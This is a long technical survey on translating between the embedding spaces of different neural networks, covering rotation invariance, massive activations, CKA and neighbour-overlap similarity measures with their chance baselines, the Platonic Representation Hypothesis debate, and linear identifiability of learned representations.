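# Translating between the embedding spaces of different neural networks

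## Why two networks' vectors cannot be compared directly

A neural network represents each input, such as a sentence or a photograph, as a list of numbers, or vector, called the input's embedding. The vectors that a network can produce at one point in its computation, with the distances and directions among them, make up an embedding space. Two networks trained separately may encode much the same content about a sentence in vectors that look unrelated. Translating between their spaces means finding a function, the translator, that takes a vector from one network and returns a vector meant for the other. In *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks*, Moschella (2024) asked whether a network's representations are specific to one trained instance or carry over to others.

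### Layers, hidden states and sentence vectors

Most networks that handle text today are transformers. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes the version in Meta's Llama models, whose design strongly influenced later open models such as Qwen and Mistral. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a finite vocabulary, and a table supplies a vector for each token. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector at every position, partly by drawing on earlier positions and partly by processing the position on its own. The vector at one layer and one position is called a hidden state, or activation. After the last layer, a single matrix called the prediction head converts the hidden state into scores for every token in the vocabulary, which give the next token's probabilities.

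A text-generating model has a hidden state for every token at every layer, and none of them is the embedding of the sentence. A sentence encoder returns one vector per text. According to *Hierarchical Semantic Retrieval with Cobweb* (2025), the usual method is to average the final hidden states and then train the network so that vectors point the same way for texts with related meanings but not for unrelated texts. The last hidden state of a text-generating model has had no such training. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) points out that its job is to predict the next token, and lists workarounds, such as asking the model to compress the sentence into one word and using the hidden state at the end of that request. Further training is another option. *Neurograf v1* (2026) turned two Romanian text-generating models into encoders by averaging their final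 hidden states and training the whole model further on pairs of related texts. The distinction matters for translation because a result about encoders, whose vectors are trained to be compared by angle, may not hold for hidden states.

The standard comparison by angle is cosine similarity, the sum of the products of matching coordinates divided by the two lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

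Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Top-1 retrieval uses it to find the nearest neighbour of each translated vector among n candidates from the target network, and measures how often that neighbour belongs to the same input. Random guessing scores 1/n on average, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance with two candidates but very good with ten thousand.

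### A rotation that changes every vector and no output

Suppose network A has a hidden layer with only two coordinates, x and y. Its next layer computes 2x − y, and a positive result means "animal". Network B is a copy of A with every hidden vector rotated 90 degrees anticlockwise, which sends (x, y) to (−y, x). The weights of B's next layer are rotated the same way, so that layer computes x + 2y.

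| Input | Vector in A | Output of A | Vector in B | Output of B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cat | (3, 1) | 5 | (−1, 3) | 5 |
| dog | (2, 2) | 2 | (−2, 2) | 2 |
| invoice | (−1, 2) | −4 | (−2, −1) | −4 |

The two networks' outputs are identical. The cosines within each network also match, at 0.89 between cat and dog and −0.14 between cat and invoice. But the cosine between A's vector and B's vector for the same input is always 0, and the nearest neighbour of B's cat among A's vectors is invoice, with a cosine of 0.99. Top-1 retrieval accuracy over the three words is 1/3, which is chance. Feeding B's vectors into A's next layer gives −5, −6 and −3, so none of the words is classified as an animal.

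Training adjusts weights to reduce errors in the output. Networks A and B make identical errors, so training on the data does not favor one over the other. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (Han, 2026) gives the general case in a few lines of code. If a hidden vector h is multiplied by any matrix Q that rotates or reflects, and the next layer's weights W are multiplied by the transpose of Q, the two changes cancel: (hQ)(QᵀW) = hW. Han also rotated real hidden states from the twelfth layer of a small Qwen2.5 model. The squared difference between the originals and the rotated copies grew to about 700,000, while scores that depend only on relations among the vectors did not change.

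Rotations and reflections are orthogonal maps, which preserve all lengths and angles. An affine map multiplies a vector by a matrix, which may also stretch or shear it, and then adds a fixed vector.

The cancellation is more complicated in a full transformer, because the layers add to a running vector and normalise it. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento et al., 2024) proves that it still works under two conditions. The same rotation must apply from the token table to the prediction head, since every layer adds its output to the running vector. The normalisation must also only rescale a vector by its length, which a rotation does not change. LayerNorm, an older type of normalisation, also subtracts the average of the coordinates, and this singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains.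 Models that use LayerNorm must first be rewritten to move the subtraction into the neighbouring weights, which does not change their outputs. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) proves the same invariance of outputs and raises the concern that a rotated copy of a model can generally go undetected.

Separately trained networks could therefore differ by a rotation. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) tested whether they do by comparing nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small open language model, trained from different random seeds. The rotation that best fits one copy's hidden states to another's is as large as a random rotation, to within 0.1%. McCann then took a sparse autoencoder, an interpretability tool that rebuilds a hidden state from a few entries of a learned dictionary of directions, and applied it to a copy it had not been trained on. It was less accurate than always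 predicting the average hidden state, but a single fitted rotation restored it to nearly its original accuracy. The study is by a single independent researcher, covers models of at most 70 million parameters, and leaves open whether the results replicate above 10 billion.

A rotation accounts for much, but not all, of the difference between the vectors of networks with different designs. In *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment*, Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on the vectors of one frozen encoder and fed them the vectors of another. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, average accuracy was 0.95 with the classifier's own encoder and 0.16 with another, where guessing would give 0.10. Applying a fitted orthogonal map to the other encoder's vectors raised accuracy to 0.93. On AG News, a set of news items in four classes, average accuracy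 was 0.73 with the classifier's own encoder, 0.25 (exactly chance) with another, and 0.66 with the map.

### What else differs between real models

The most obvious obstacle is that two networks' vectors can have different numbers of coordinates. *Map of Encoders* (2026) catalogues sentence encoders with 384, 768 and 4,096 coordinates, and the cosine between vectors of different sizes is undefined. Maiorca and colleagues pad the shorter vectors with zeros; a rectangular matrix can also map from one space to the other. The spaces also differ in origin and scale, so Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, subtracts each space's average vector and scales every vector to length 1 before fitting the translation.

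In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a few coordinates of a model's hidden states take enormous values at a few positions, typically the first token. In LLaMA2-7B the largest value was 2,622, against a median magnitude of 0.2. The coordinates differ between models: they are 1415 and 2533 in LLaMA2-7B, 2100 and 4743 in LLaMA2-13B, and 2070 and 3398 in Mixtral-8x7B. The large values hardly vary with the input, yet the model depends on them. Setting just four of them to zero cut LLaMA2-7B's accuracy on a group of standard tests from 69% to 37%, and its ability to predict ordinary text collapsed. Setting them to their average values did no harm. Sun, Canziani and colleagues report the same phenomenon in Llama 3 and Qwen3.

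A few large, nearly constant coordinates will dominate a translator's least-squares fit unless someone removes or rescales them first. A 1% error on a coordinate of 2,622 adds about 690 to the squared error, whereas getting a median coordinate entirely wrong adds 0.04. The fit will therefore neglect the coordinates that distinguish one input from another.

Hidden states also have to be matched between models, because each model produces one per token and models split text differently. Tokenization hardly matters for sentence encoders, which return one vector per text. *SharedSAE* (2026) gives the example of "1989", which is one token in one model and "198" followed by "9" in another. It steps through both token sequences until the pieces spell the same text, then keeps the hidden state at the last token of each piece. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reports that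 this kind of matching succeeds on more than 99% of texts and fails mostly on odd symbols and emoji, so finding matched positions is close to a solved problem. The difference in vocabularies still matters when a model has to produce tokens from another model's vectors. *XBridge* (2026) reports that 85% of Llama-3.1's 128,256 tokens are also in Qwen2.5's vocabulary, but only 32% of Mistral-7B's 32,768 are.

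### What people want translation for

The most mundane use of translation is in search. A company that stores millions of document embeddings and then adopts a better encoder would have to encode every document again, because the new query vectors can't be compared directly with the old document vectors. *Drift-Adapter* (2025) instead maps each new query into the old space, using a translator fitted on a sample of documents that both encoders have processed. According to *When the Bill Falls* (2026), this keeps 95–99% of the search quality that full re-encoding would give and takes under ten microseconds per query. That paper also argues that reusing the old index only postpones the re-encoding for a company that intends to switch fully to the new encoder.

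A translator can also make a classifier reusable with another network's embeddings. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, trained classifiers on one vendor's embeddings and ran them on another's through an affine map. When they ran a classifier built for OpenAI's embeddings on vectors from Qwen, accuracy on AG News went from 92.6% to 91.9%. In the worst case they list, with Gemini vectors in a classifier built for Cohere's, accuracy fell from 97.0% to 91.2% on a set of questions sorted by type. Interpretability researchers have a similar motive, since a dictionary of directions takes a lot of work to train and label. McCann's rotation and *SharedSAE*'s single dictionary for several models both avoid repeating that work for each model.

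More ambitious uses connect the networks themselves. Stitching feeds the output of one network's early layers into another's late layers, either to build a hybrid or to test whether the two compute with compatible vectors. One language model might also send another its hidden states instead of text. *XBridge* attempts this with Llama or Mistral as the sender and Qwen as the receiver.

### Three degrees of success

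These uses have different requirements, which claims that "translation works" often fail to distinguish. The weakest claim is that the two spaces have similar geometry, meaning that inputs close together in one are also close together in the other. A stronger claim is that each translated vector is closer to its true counterpart than to any other candidate, so the two can be matched. The strongest is that the receiving network computes correctly with the translated vector.

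Two embedding spaces can have similar geometry without it being possible to match individual texts between them. Suppose two encoders both place legal texts in one cluster and sports reports in another, with the clusters equally far apart, but arrange the texts within each cluster in unrelated ways. A similarity score over all pairs of texts will be high because it mostly measures the gap between the clusters. However, a sports report translated from one space to the other will land in the sports cluster next to the wrong report.

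Matching also doesn't guarantee that the receiving network will work. Retrieval tests only whether the correct candidate is nearer than the others, so it doesn't measure anything that all candidates share. Massive activations are nearly constant across inputs, so they don't help distinguish one input from another. A translator could drop them at the first token without affecting retrieval at any other position, yet LLaMA2-7B's performance would collapse when it ran on the resulting hidden states.

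Han found that a language model's hidden states can closely match another model's geometry while the model still predicts text poorly. He damaged language models and then trained them until their hidden states had almost exactly the original geometry, with a similarity score of about 0.99 out of 1. Their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was still 100 to 10,000 times worse than the original's. Training on the outputs alone restored the models, although their hidden states came no closer to the original geometry. Han tested repaired copies, not translators, but his results are a reason for caution about any method whose only evidence is a similarity score.

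Even the strongest claim about translation must specify which component receives the translated vectors. A classifier with four possible answers tolerates errors that a prediction head repeatedly choosing among 150,000 tokens does not. Gorbett and Jana's affine maps kept most of the classification accuracy for every pair of encoders they list, but when they passed one model's final hidden states to another model's prediction head, only some of the 34 pairs produced coherent text.

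## Measuring how alike two spaces are, and whether models converge

Before fitting a translator, one can measure how similar two embedding spaces are with little computation, using only paired examples. The result is a single score, where 1 means a perfect match. This score helps test the weakest claim about translation, that the two spaces have similar geometry. It is easy to misread because two sets of random vectors can score 0.5 on the most popular measure. Much of the recent dispute over whether capable networks converge on one representation is about how to correct for such inflated scores.

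### Two measures of similarity

Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two tables of inner products. Let X hold the first network's vectors for n inputs, one row per input, after subtracting the average row, and let Y hold the second network's vectors for the same inputs in the same order. The inner products between all pairs of rows in X fill an n × n table, and those in Y fill another. CKA is the cosine similarity between these tables, treating each as one long list of numbers. An equivalent formula uses the vectors directly:

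CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of a matrix M. The two networks can have different numbers of coordinates, since both tables are n × n.

Rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling either space doesn't change CKA, nor does adding a fixed vector to every embedding. Stretching some directions more than others does change it. Suppose a space has 100 uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance, and a copy of it has one coordinate multiplied by ten. CKA between the two is only about 0.2, although dividing that coordinate by ten would translate the copy perfectly. So a low CKA doesn't rule out a good affine translator. The theory of linear identifiability guarantees agreement only up to an invertible linear map, so it doesn't guarantee a high CKA.

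Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap compares lists of neighbours. For each input i, let N_X(i) be the k other inputs closest to it in the first space and N_Y(i) the k closest in the second. The score is the average share that the two lists have in common:

mKNN(X, Y) = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

With k = 10, a score of 0.3 means that, on average, three of an input's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both spaces. The score stays the same under any change that preserves every input's list of neighbours. This includes all the changes that don't affect CKA, as well as much larger ones, such as squaring all the distances or moving two clusters further apart.

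The two measures can disagree badly. In the earlier example of the legal texts and sports reports, CKA is high because of the gap between the two clusters. But neighbour overlap is only about twice the chance level, because the neighbours come from the correct half of the data but are otherwise random.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that a claim that two representations are equivalent must specify which changes count as mere changes of description. They rank three common answers by how much they allow: rotations, reflections and shifts; those plus uniform rescaling; and all invertible affine maps. So a CKA of 0.2 and a near-perfect affine translation between the same two spaces don't contradict each other, because they measure similarity under different sets of allowed changes.

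### What unrelated vectors score

Suppose both networks produce unrelated noise, each with d independent coordinates of variance 1. Each entry of XᵀY is then a sum of n products of unrelated numbers. The sum averages zero, but its square averages n − 1. There are d² entries, so the numerator of CKA averages d²(n − 1). Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, prove an equivalent result and conclude that the chance baseline grows approximately in proportion to d/n.

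That approximation is too crude when d is close to n, because noise inflates the denominator too. XᵀX has d diagonal entries close to n − 1, and about d² other entries whose squares average n − 1. So ‖XᵀX‖² is about d(n − 1)² + d²(n − 1), and the same goes for Y. Dividing gives

chance CKA ≈ d / (n − 1 + d)

If two spaces are unrelated, each of an input's k neighbours in one space has a probability of k/(n − 1) of being among its k neighbours in the other. The expected neighbour overlap score is therefore k/(n − 1), however many coordinates the vectors have.

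| Inputs | CKA of noise, 1,000 coordinates | CKA of noise, 4,000 coordinates | Neighbour overlap of noise, k = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,001 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.010 |
| 10,001 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.001 |

CKA gives misleadingly high scores in very wide spaces because random vectors there are nearly at right angles to each other. The table of inner products then has large values on its diagonal, where each input is compared with itself, and values near zero elsewhere, so any two such tables look alike regardless of the inputs.

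The problem remains even when the spaces really are related. Gröger and colleagues consider two spaces in which half the variance is signal shared by both and half is noise particular to each. Their CKA would be 0.25 with unlimited inputs, but with a fixed number of inputs the measured value climbs towards 1 as the spaces gain dimensions.

The chance baseline for real embeddings depends on how many directions they vary along. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) give an exact formula for the average CKA after randomly re-pairing n inputs, √(P_X P_Y) / (n − 1). Here P is a space's participation ratio, or effective dimension. It is the square of the summed variances along the space's principal directions, divided by the sum of the squared variances. P equals the number of directions if the variance is spread evenly over them, and 1 if all the variance lies along one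 direction. Two models with thousands of coordinates but an effective dimension of 50 each have a chance baseline of 0.05 with 1,001 inputs. The 1,001 noise vectors sampled for the table have an effective dimension of about 500, which again gives 0.50.

The formula helps answer an objection from Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*. They doubt that intuitions from random matrices apply to networks, whose vectors are highly structured. They think wider models score higher instead because a wider space has room for feature directions to lie closer to right angles, so the features interfere less with each other. In dictionaries of directions extracted from 30 models, the directions were closer to right angles in wider models, but the raw embeddings were not. This may well be part of the explanation. But the formula of Shi and colleagues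 holds for any two fixed sets of vectors, structured or not, so real models have the baseline too, and only its size is in question.

Some measures, such as those from canonical correlation analysis, are unaffected by any invertible linear map. Although they seem best suited to an affine translator, Gröger and colleagues report that the average correlation between unrelated vectors peaks when the number of coordinates is about equal to the number of inputs. This is to be expected, because with that many coordinates a linear map can match almost anything.

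### Measuring the baseline by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues recommend measuring the baseline instead of deriving it, which works for any similarity score:

1. Compute the score s with the true pairing.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y, so that each vector from the first network meets the vector of a random input from the second, and compute the score again. Do this K times. In their simulations K is 200.
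3. Sort all K + 1 scores, including the true one, and take the value at position ⌈(1 − α)(K + 1)⌉ as the threshold τ. With α = 0.05 and K = 200, this is the 191st of 201 values.
4. Report (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

A perfect match still scores 1 after this correction. A raw CKA of 0.6 becomes 0.2 if the threshold is 0.5, and 0.56 if the threshold is 0.09. The p-value is one plus the number of shuffled scores at least as high as s, all divided by K + 1, so with 200 shuffles it cannot fall below about 0.005.

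Many studies compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two models with 32 layers each give 1,024 pairs, and the best of 1,024 chance scores is higher than a typical one. Deeper models have more pairs, so they can look more similar for that reason alone. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues apply the same shuffle to all layers of the second model, recompute every pair and keep only the maximum. The true maximum has to exceed the shuffled maxima. Correcting each pair separately and then picking the best one doesn't work. In their simulation with unrelated random layers, scores corrected this way still rose with the number of layers.

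The shuffle assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If they come in groups, such as sentences from the same document, Gröger and colleagues advise shuffling either within groups or whole groups at a time. This matters for translation because an ordinary shuffle also breaks up coarse categories. Two encoders that agree only on which texts are legal and which are about sports would easily pass a test that uses an ordinary shuffle, but would fail one that shuffles texts within each category.

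### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024 Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed that networks trained with different data, objectives and kinds of input converge towards a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. If it is right, translation between models should get easier as models improve.

Huh and colleagues' main evidence compares vision models with language models. They gave the vision model images from Wikipedia and the language model the captions, then measured how much an image's nearest neighbours among the images overlapped with its caption's nearest neighbours among the captions. The overlap was greater for language models that performed better. They proposed three causes. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks narrows the options. Larger networks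 are more likely to be able to reach a representation that works for all the tasks. Deep networks also tend towards simple solutions, and this tendency grows with size.

The claim goes well beyond the evidence. Shi and colleagues point out that the idealised learners in the hypothesis agree on all distances between inputs, but the data show a trend in shared neighbours, which is among the weakest forms of agreement. Bangachev and colleagues note that Huh and colleagues reported only "a very weak trend" when they tried CKA.

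Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with their correction, using 1,024 image–caption pairs and 204 pairs of models. The embeddings had up to eight times as many coordinates as inputs, which is far into the range where chance matters. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability ranking from 0.86 to 0.45. For a score based on the mismatch left after the best rotation, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85. A high correlation can occur even when the trend is very weak, because correlation measures how closely points follow a line, not how steep the line is.

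They also tried a version of CKA that gives weight only to close pairs of inputs, and found no similarity above chance. In their interpretation, models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart the neighbours are. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and present it as a refinement, since agreement on the whole geometry would imply agreement on neighbours but not the reverse. The pattern also held between video and language models if the video models were large enough. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict how an environment responds to actions. They found that neighbour overlap with a reference model tended to rise during training if the model encoded images with a transformer, but stayed low if it used a convolutional network.

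A rising trend can occur even when there is very little agreement. Shi and colleagues measured neighbour overlap with k = 10 on increasingly large sets of captioned photographs. For the median pair of a vision model and a language model, the overlap was 0.091 with 256 photographs, against a chance baseline of 0.039. With 16,384 photographs, it was 0.0085, which is 14 times the chance baseline for a set that size but only one shared neighbour for every twelve photographs.

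Koepke and colleagues had reported the same collapse in *Back into Plato's Cave* and concluded that models share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues attribute the collapse at least partly to the choice of k. The tenth-nearest of 16,384 photographs is much closer than the tenth-nearest of 256, so the larger set tests finer distinctions. When they raised k in proportion to the size of the set, the overlap stayed roughly stable. They are right that k matters when comparing studies, but the collapse is still a problem for translation, because picking the right candidate out of 16,384 requires those fine distinctions.

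The overlap fell much less between related models as the set grew. It hardly changed between copies of Pythia-410M trained from different random seeds, fell slowly between vision models, and fell quickly between vision and language models.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue on philosophical grounds that no similarity score can show what two models represent. An internal state that responds to dogs also responds to certain patterns of light and to some horses seen in the dark. Two models could share all of these correlations, and it would still be undetermined whether the state stands for dogs. Landau and Keren accept that the scores may show that models organise information in similar ways, but not that models are recovering the structure of reality. Translation requires only the weaker claim, because a translator has to find the vector that plays the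 same role in the other network, whatever that vector represents.

### Whether the correction removes a real trend

In October 2026 Shi and colleagues argued that the correction itself can make the trend in CKA disappear. The corrected score is the score of the best-matching pair of layers minus a threshold. That threshold depends on the pair with the highest chance baseline, meaning the layers with the highest effective dimension, which may be a different pair. If the highest baseline grows faster with model size than the best match does, the corrected score falls while the raw score rises.

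Suppose a small language model reaches a best CKA of 0.30 with a vision model, against a threshold of 0.10, and a large one reaches 0.40 against a threshold of 0.30. The corrected scores are 0.22 and 0.14, so the larger model now looks less similar to the vision model. This reversal can't happen with neighbour overlap, because its chance baseline is k/(n − 1) at every layer of every model.

Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models, each paired with 17 vision models. The table gives the rank correlation between a language model's size and its best CKA, averaged over the vision models.

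| Language models | Before correction | After correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend held only in Pythia, where the raw score grew by 0.024 with each doubling of parameters and the threshold by 0.0063. In the other three families, the highest baseline grew at least as fast as the raw score. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the correction didn't change the sign of the trend in any family. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

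The reply seems right. The shuffle is a valid test of whether two spaces are related at all, but a corrected maximum mixes the score of one pair of layers with the baseline of another, so it tracks growth in similarity poorly. The reply does not vindicate the original hypothesis, though, because the evidence for any trend is thin. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA contribute three sizes each, and three models fall into perfect order by chance one time in six. The trend also depends on preprocessing. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme values before scaling each vector to length 1. At the middle layers of BLOOMZ, this gives trends of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap. When Shi and colleagues scaled the vectors without clipping, the trends became −1.00 and −0.92. So even the trend in neighbour overlap, which everyone in the dispute accepts, can reverse with a minor technical choice. The language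 models in the table date from 2022 and 2023, so the comparison is worth repeating on current ones.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) made a different criticism. Neighbour overlap is local and concerns only which inputs are related, whereas CKA is global and depends on distances, so either property could explain a difference in their results. To separate the two properties, You and colleagues used a global measure that doesn't depend on distances. They built each model's minimum spanning tree, the set of n − 1 links that joins all n inputs with the least total length, and counted the share of links that two models have in common. They also made stricter versions of this measure and neighbour overlap, in which a shared link counts for less the more its length differs between the models.

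The share of common links rose with model capacity, as neighbour overlap did, and the rise remained after the shuffling correction. When the lengths also had to agree, the scores fell and the trend flattened at both scales. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, locally and globally, but much less on distances. Some of the drop in scores is inevitable because the tests are so strict. In the middle setting, a length difference of 1% cuts a link's weight to 0.37, and 10% cuts it to almost nothing. The flattening is more informative, since larger models could have agreed more closely on lengths but apparently didn't.

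The global part of this conclusion is doubtful. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these make up about 88% of the links two models share. The measure therefore captures mostly the same information as neighbour overlap with k = 1. Nearly all pairs of models also shared more of the remaining links than expected by chance, but this agreement showed no clear trend with model size.

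Shi and colleagues tested whether a single smooth curve could convert one model's squared distances into the other's. After the best straight-line fit, allowing any increasing curve explained at most about a tenth of a percent more of the mismatch in the median pair of models. The vision and language models therefore differ in how far apart they place particular pairs of inputs, not just in the scale they use for distance.

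### Untrained models that score higher than trained ones

Two language models that read the same text should have more in common than a model of images and a model of captions. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 14 language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They gave the models 800 questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions, and compared the hidden states at the last token of each question. The average CKA across all pairs of models was 0.612. It was higher, at 0.864, when they repeated the measurement with untrained, randomly initialised versions of the models.

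Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity between language models comes from their shared architecture. They argue that untrained transformers are alike because they process text in the same way, and that training makes them less alike as each develops its own computations. The remaining similarity is in how they encode the input. Usama and Chang would restrict the Platonic hypothesis to this early stage of processing, but they don't claim to refute it.

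Chance could account for a good part of either CKA figure, because the test uses only 800 questions and the vectors have well over a thousand coordinates. However, neighbour overlap with k = 5 shows the same pattern, at 0.592 for untrained models and 0.435 for trained ones, and its chance baseline is just 0.006. So untrained models do share neighbours in this test. A plausible reason is that an untrained network still mixes the vectors of the words it receives, and random mixing roughly preserves distances, so questions with similar wording end up close together in any such network. If so, the high score reflects shared wording, and a lower score between trained models could still reflect more agreement about meaning.

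A rival explanation is that massive activations, the few very large coordinates of trained language models, distort the comparison. Subtracting the average, as Usama and Chang do, removes the constant part of such a coordinate but leaves its variation, which can still exceed that of all the others. CKA then mostly compares how these few coordinates vary. If two models have 1,000 coordinates each, of which 999 are unrelated and one is identical in both and ten times larger than the rest, their true CKA is 0.91. If the large coordinate instead varies differently in the two models, CKA can be close to zero even though all the others match. Untrained networks have probably not developed such coordinates, so their scores would not be distorted.

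Usama and Chang's results don't show which of these explanations is right. Their neighbour overlap agrees with their CKA, which is evidence against an error specific to CKA. But the effect of clipping on the BLOOMZ trends suggests that large coordinates also dominate the distances that determine neighbours. A preprint on injecting one model's activations into another found the opposite order for neighbour overlap, so the pattern isn't universal. Repeating the comparison after clipping or rescaling the coordinates would be a simple way to test the explanations.

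Usama and Chang split each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier can first predict whether the model will answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. The gap exceeded 0.40 in 89 of 91 pairs, so it is probably not due to a few unusual models. This suggests that hidden states from earlier layers are a better starting point for translation than those close to the output.

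They also found higher CKA on questions that most models got wrong (0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830), although mathematics showed the reverse. The two groups contain only 201 and 224 questions, so the chance baseline is high, and it could differ between the groups if their effective dimensions do. The CKA of 0.912 on the five questions that every model solved is uninformative, because five random vectors in a space this wide would also score close to 1.

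A last experiment tested both whether models share information and whether they use it. Usama and Chang trained a classifier to predict from one model's hidden states whether it would answer correctly, then applied the classifier to another model. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always giving the more common answer. Deleting the directions that the classifier relied on changed between 1.5% and 5.5% of the models' answers, depending on the questions. So the models shared a little information about correctness but hardly depended on it, at least in the form that a linear classifier can find. Translating this information perfectly might still make no difference to the receiving model.

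### What to compute before fitting a translator

A reasonable check takes an afternoon and a few thousand paired examples:

1. Collect inputs like those that the translator will have to handle, including unusual ones, and remove duplicates. Bangachev and colleagues found that language models and text encoders agree more on frequent English words than on rare ones, so a test on common material will look too good.
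2. Choose the layers in advance. If that isn't possible, search for the best pair on one half of the inputs and report its score on the other half, or include the search in the shuffle.
3. Look at the variance of each coordinate. If a handful of coordinates account for most of it, compute every score both with and without clipping. Bangachev and colleagues found that subtracting the average vector and scaling to length 1 consistently raised the agreement between models, so these steps should be the same in every comparison.
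4. Use the debiased version of CKA, which leaves out the inner product of each input with itself and corrects for the remaining bias. Shi and colleagues show that its average over random pairings is exactly zero. With 1,001 inputs its standard deviation is about 0.0014, so even a score of 0.01 is well above chance.
5. Compute neighbour overlap at two or more values of k and state k as a share of n. Shuffle the pairs to get a threshold, and shuffle within categories if the inputs have any.
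6. Compute the same scores for untrained versions of both networks and, if possible, for two training runs of the same model. An overlap of 0.4 means something different if untrained networks reach 0.6, or if sibling models reach only 0.5.

Low scores on all of these measures suggest that translation will work poorly, but they don't prove it, because uneven stretching lowers both CKA and neighbour overlap and an affine map can undo it. The direct test is to fit an affine map on some of the pairs and measure top-1 retrieval on the rest. Holding out pairs is essential because an affine map from a space with d coordinates can generally fit d + 1 pairs exactly, even if the two networks have nothing in common.

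## What a shared training history guarantees

Fitting an affine map and testing it on held-out pairs shows whether two embedding spaces translate, but the networks' training history often predicts the result. If both networks learned the same task from the same data, theory suggests that a linear map relates their final hidden states. If both started from the same weights, even their individual coordinates may agree, in which case one network can use the other's vectors without a map.

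### The same task and data

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved the basic result for networks that end in a dot product. Such a network turns an input x into a vector f(x) with M coordinates, stores a vector g(y) for every possible output y, and gives y the probability

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

where the sum runs over all outputs y′. Language models have this form. There f(x) is the last hidden state after the text x, and the vectors g(y) are the weights of the prediction head, one vector per token. Most image classifiers have it too.

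Suppose networks 1 and 2 give exactly the same probabilities for every input. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Take two tokens, a and b. Dividing p(a | x) by p(b | x) cancels the sum, and the logarithm of the ratio is (g(a) − g(b)) · f(x). The probabilities are equal, so this number is the same in both networks.
2. Do this for M pairs of tokens, and make the M differences g(a) − g(b) the columns of a matrix, L₁ for network 1 and L₂ for network 2. The M equations become L₁ᵀf₁(x) = L₂ᵀf₂(x).
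3. If both matrices are invertible, f₂(x) = (L₂ᵀ)⁻¹L₁ᵀ f₁(x). Nothing in front of f₁(x) depends on the input, so a single linear map translates every hidden state.

This map consists entirely of prediction-head weights. If the assumptions held exactly, one could write down the translator without a single paired example.

The assumptions are strict, though. Training on the same data leads to identical probabilities only with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. Both networks need the same list of outputs, which rules out language models with different vocabularies. The token differences must also span all M directions, which Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. This condition requires at least M + 1 outputs, so a language model with tens of thousands of tokens meets it easily, but an image classifier with ten classes and 512 coordinates can't. The theorem also covers only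 the last hidden state and, in this form, only networks with equal numbers of coordinates.

The theorem relates two learned representations to each other, and neither has to represent the world accurately. For this reason, *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) distinguishes it from identifiability in the usual sense, where a network recovers the true variables behind its data, which translation doesn't require.

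Real networks only approximate the theorem's conditions, but their last layers still seem to be related almost linearly. Roeder and colleagues ran about 2,000 sentences through four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and compared their hidden states using canonical correlation, which is unaffected by invertible linear maps. The last hidden states were much more similar across the four sizes than those of three earlier layers. In small image networks, linear similarity rose with training time, the amount of data and network width.

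Usama and Chang found much lower CKA between language models in the later layers. This is consistent with the GPT-2 result, because uneven stretching lowers CKA but leaves canonical correlation unchanged. McCann found that copies of Pythia-70m are related by a rotation, which is a closer relation than the theorem guarantees, because the theorem also allows stretching and shear.

### Nearly equal outputs with unrelated vectors

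The proof needs equal probabilities, and very similar ones are not enough. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that two networks' hidden states can be far from linearly related even when their probabilities are arbitrarily close. They measured closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical.

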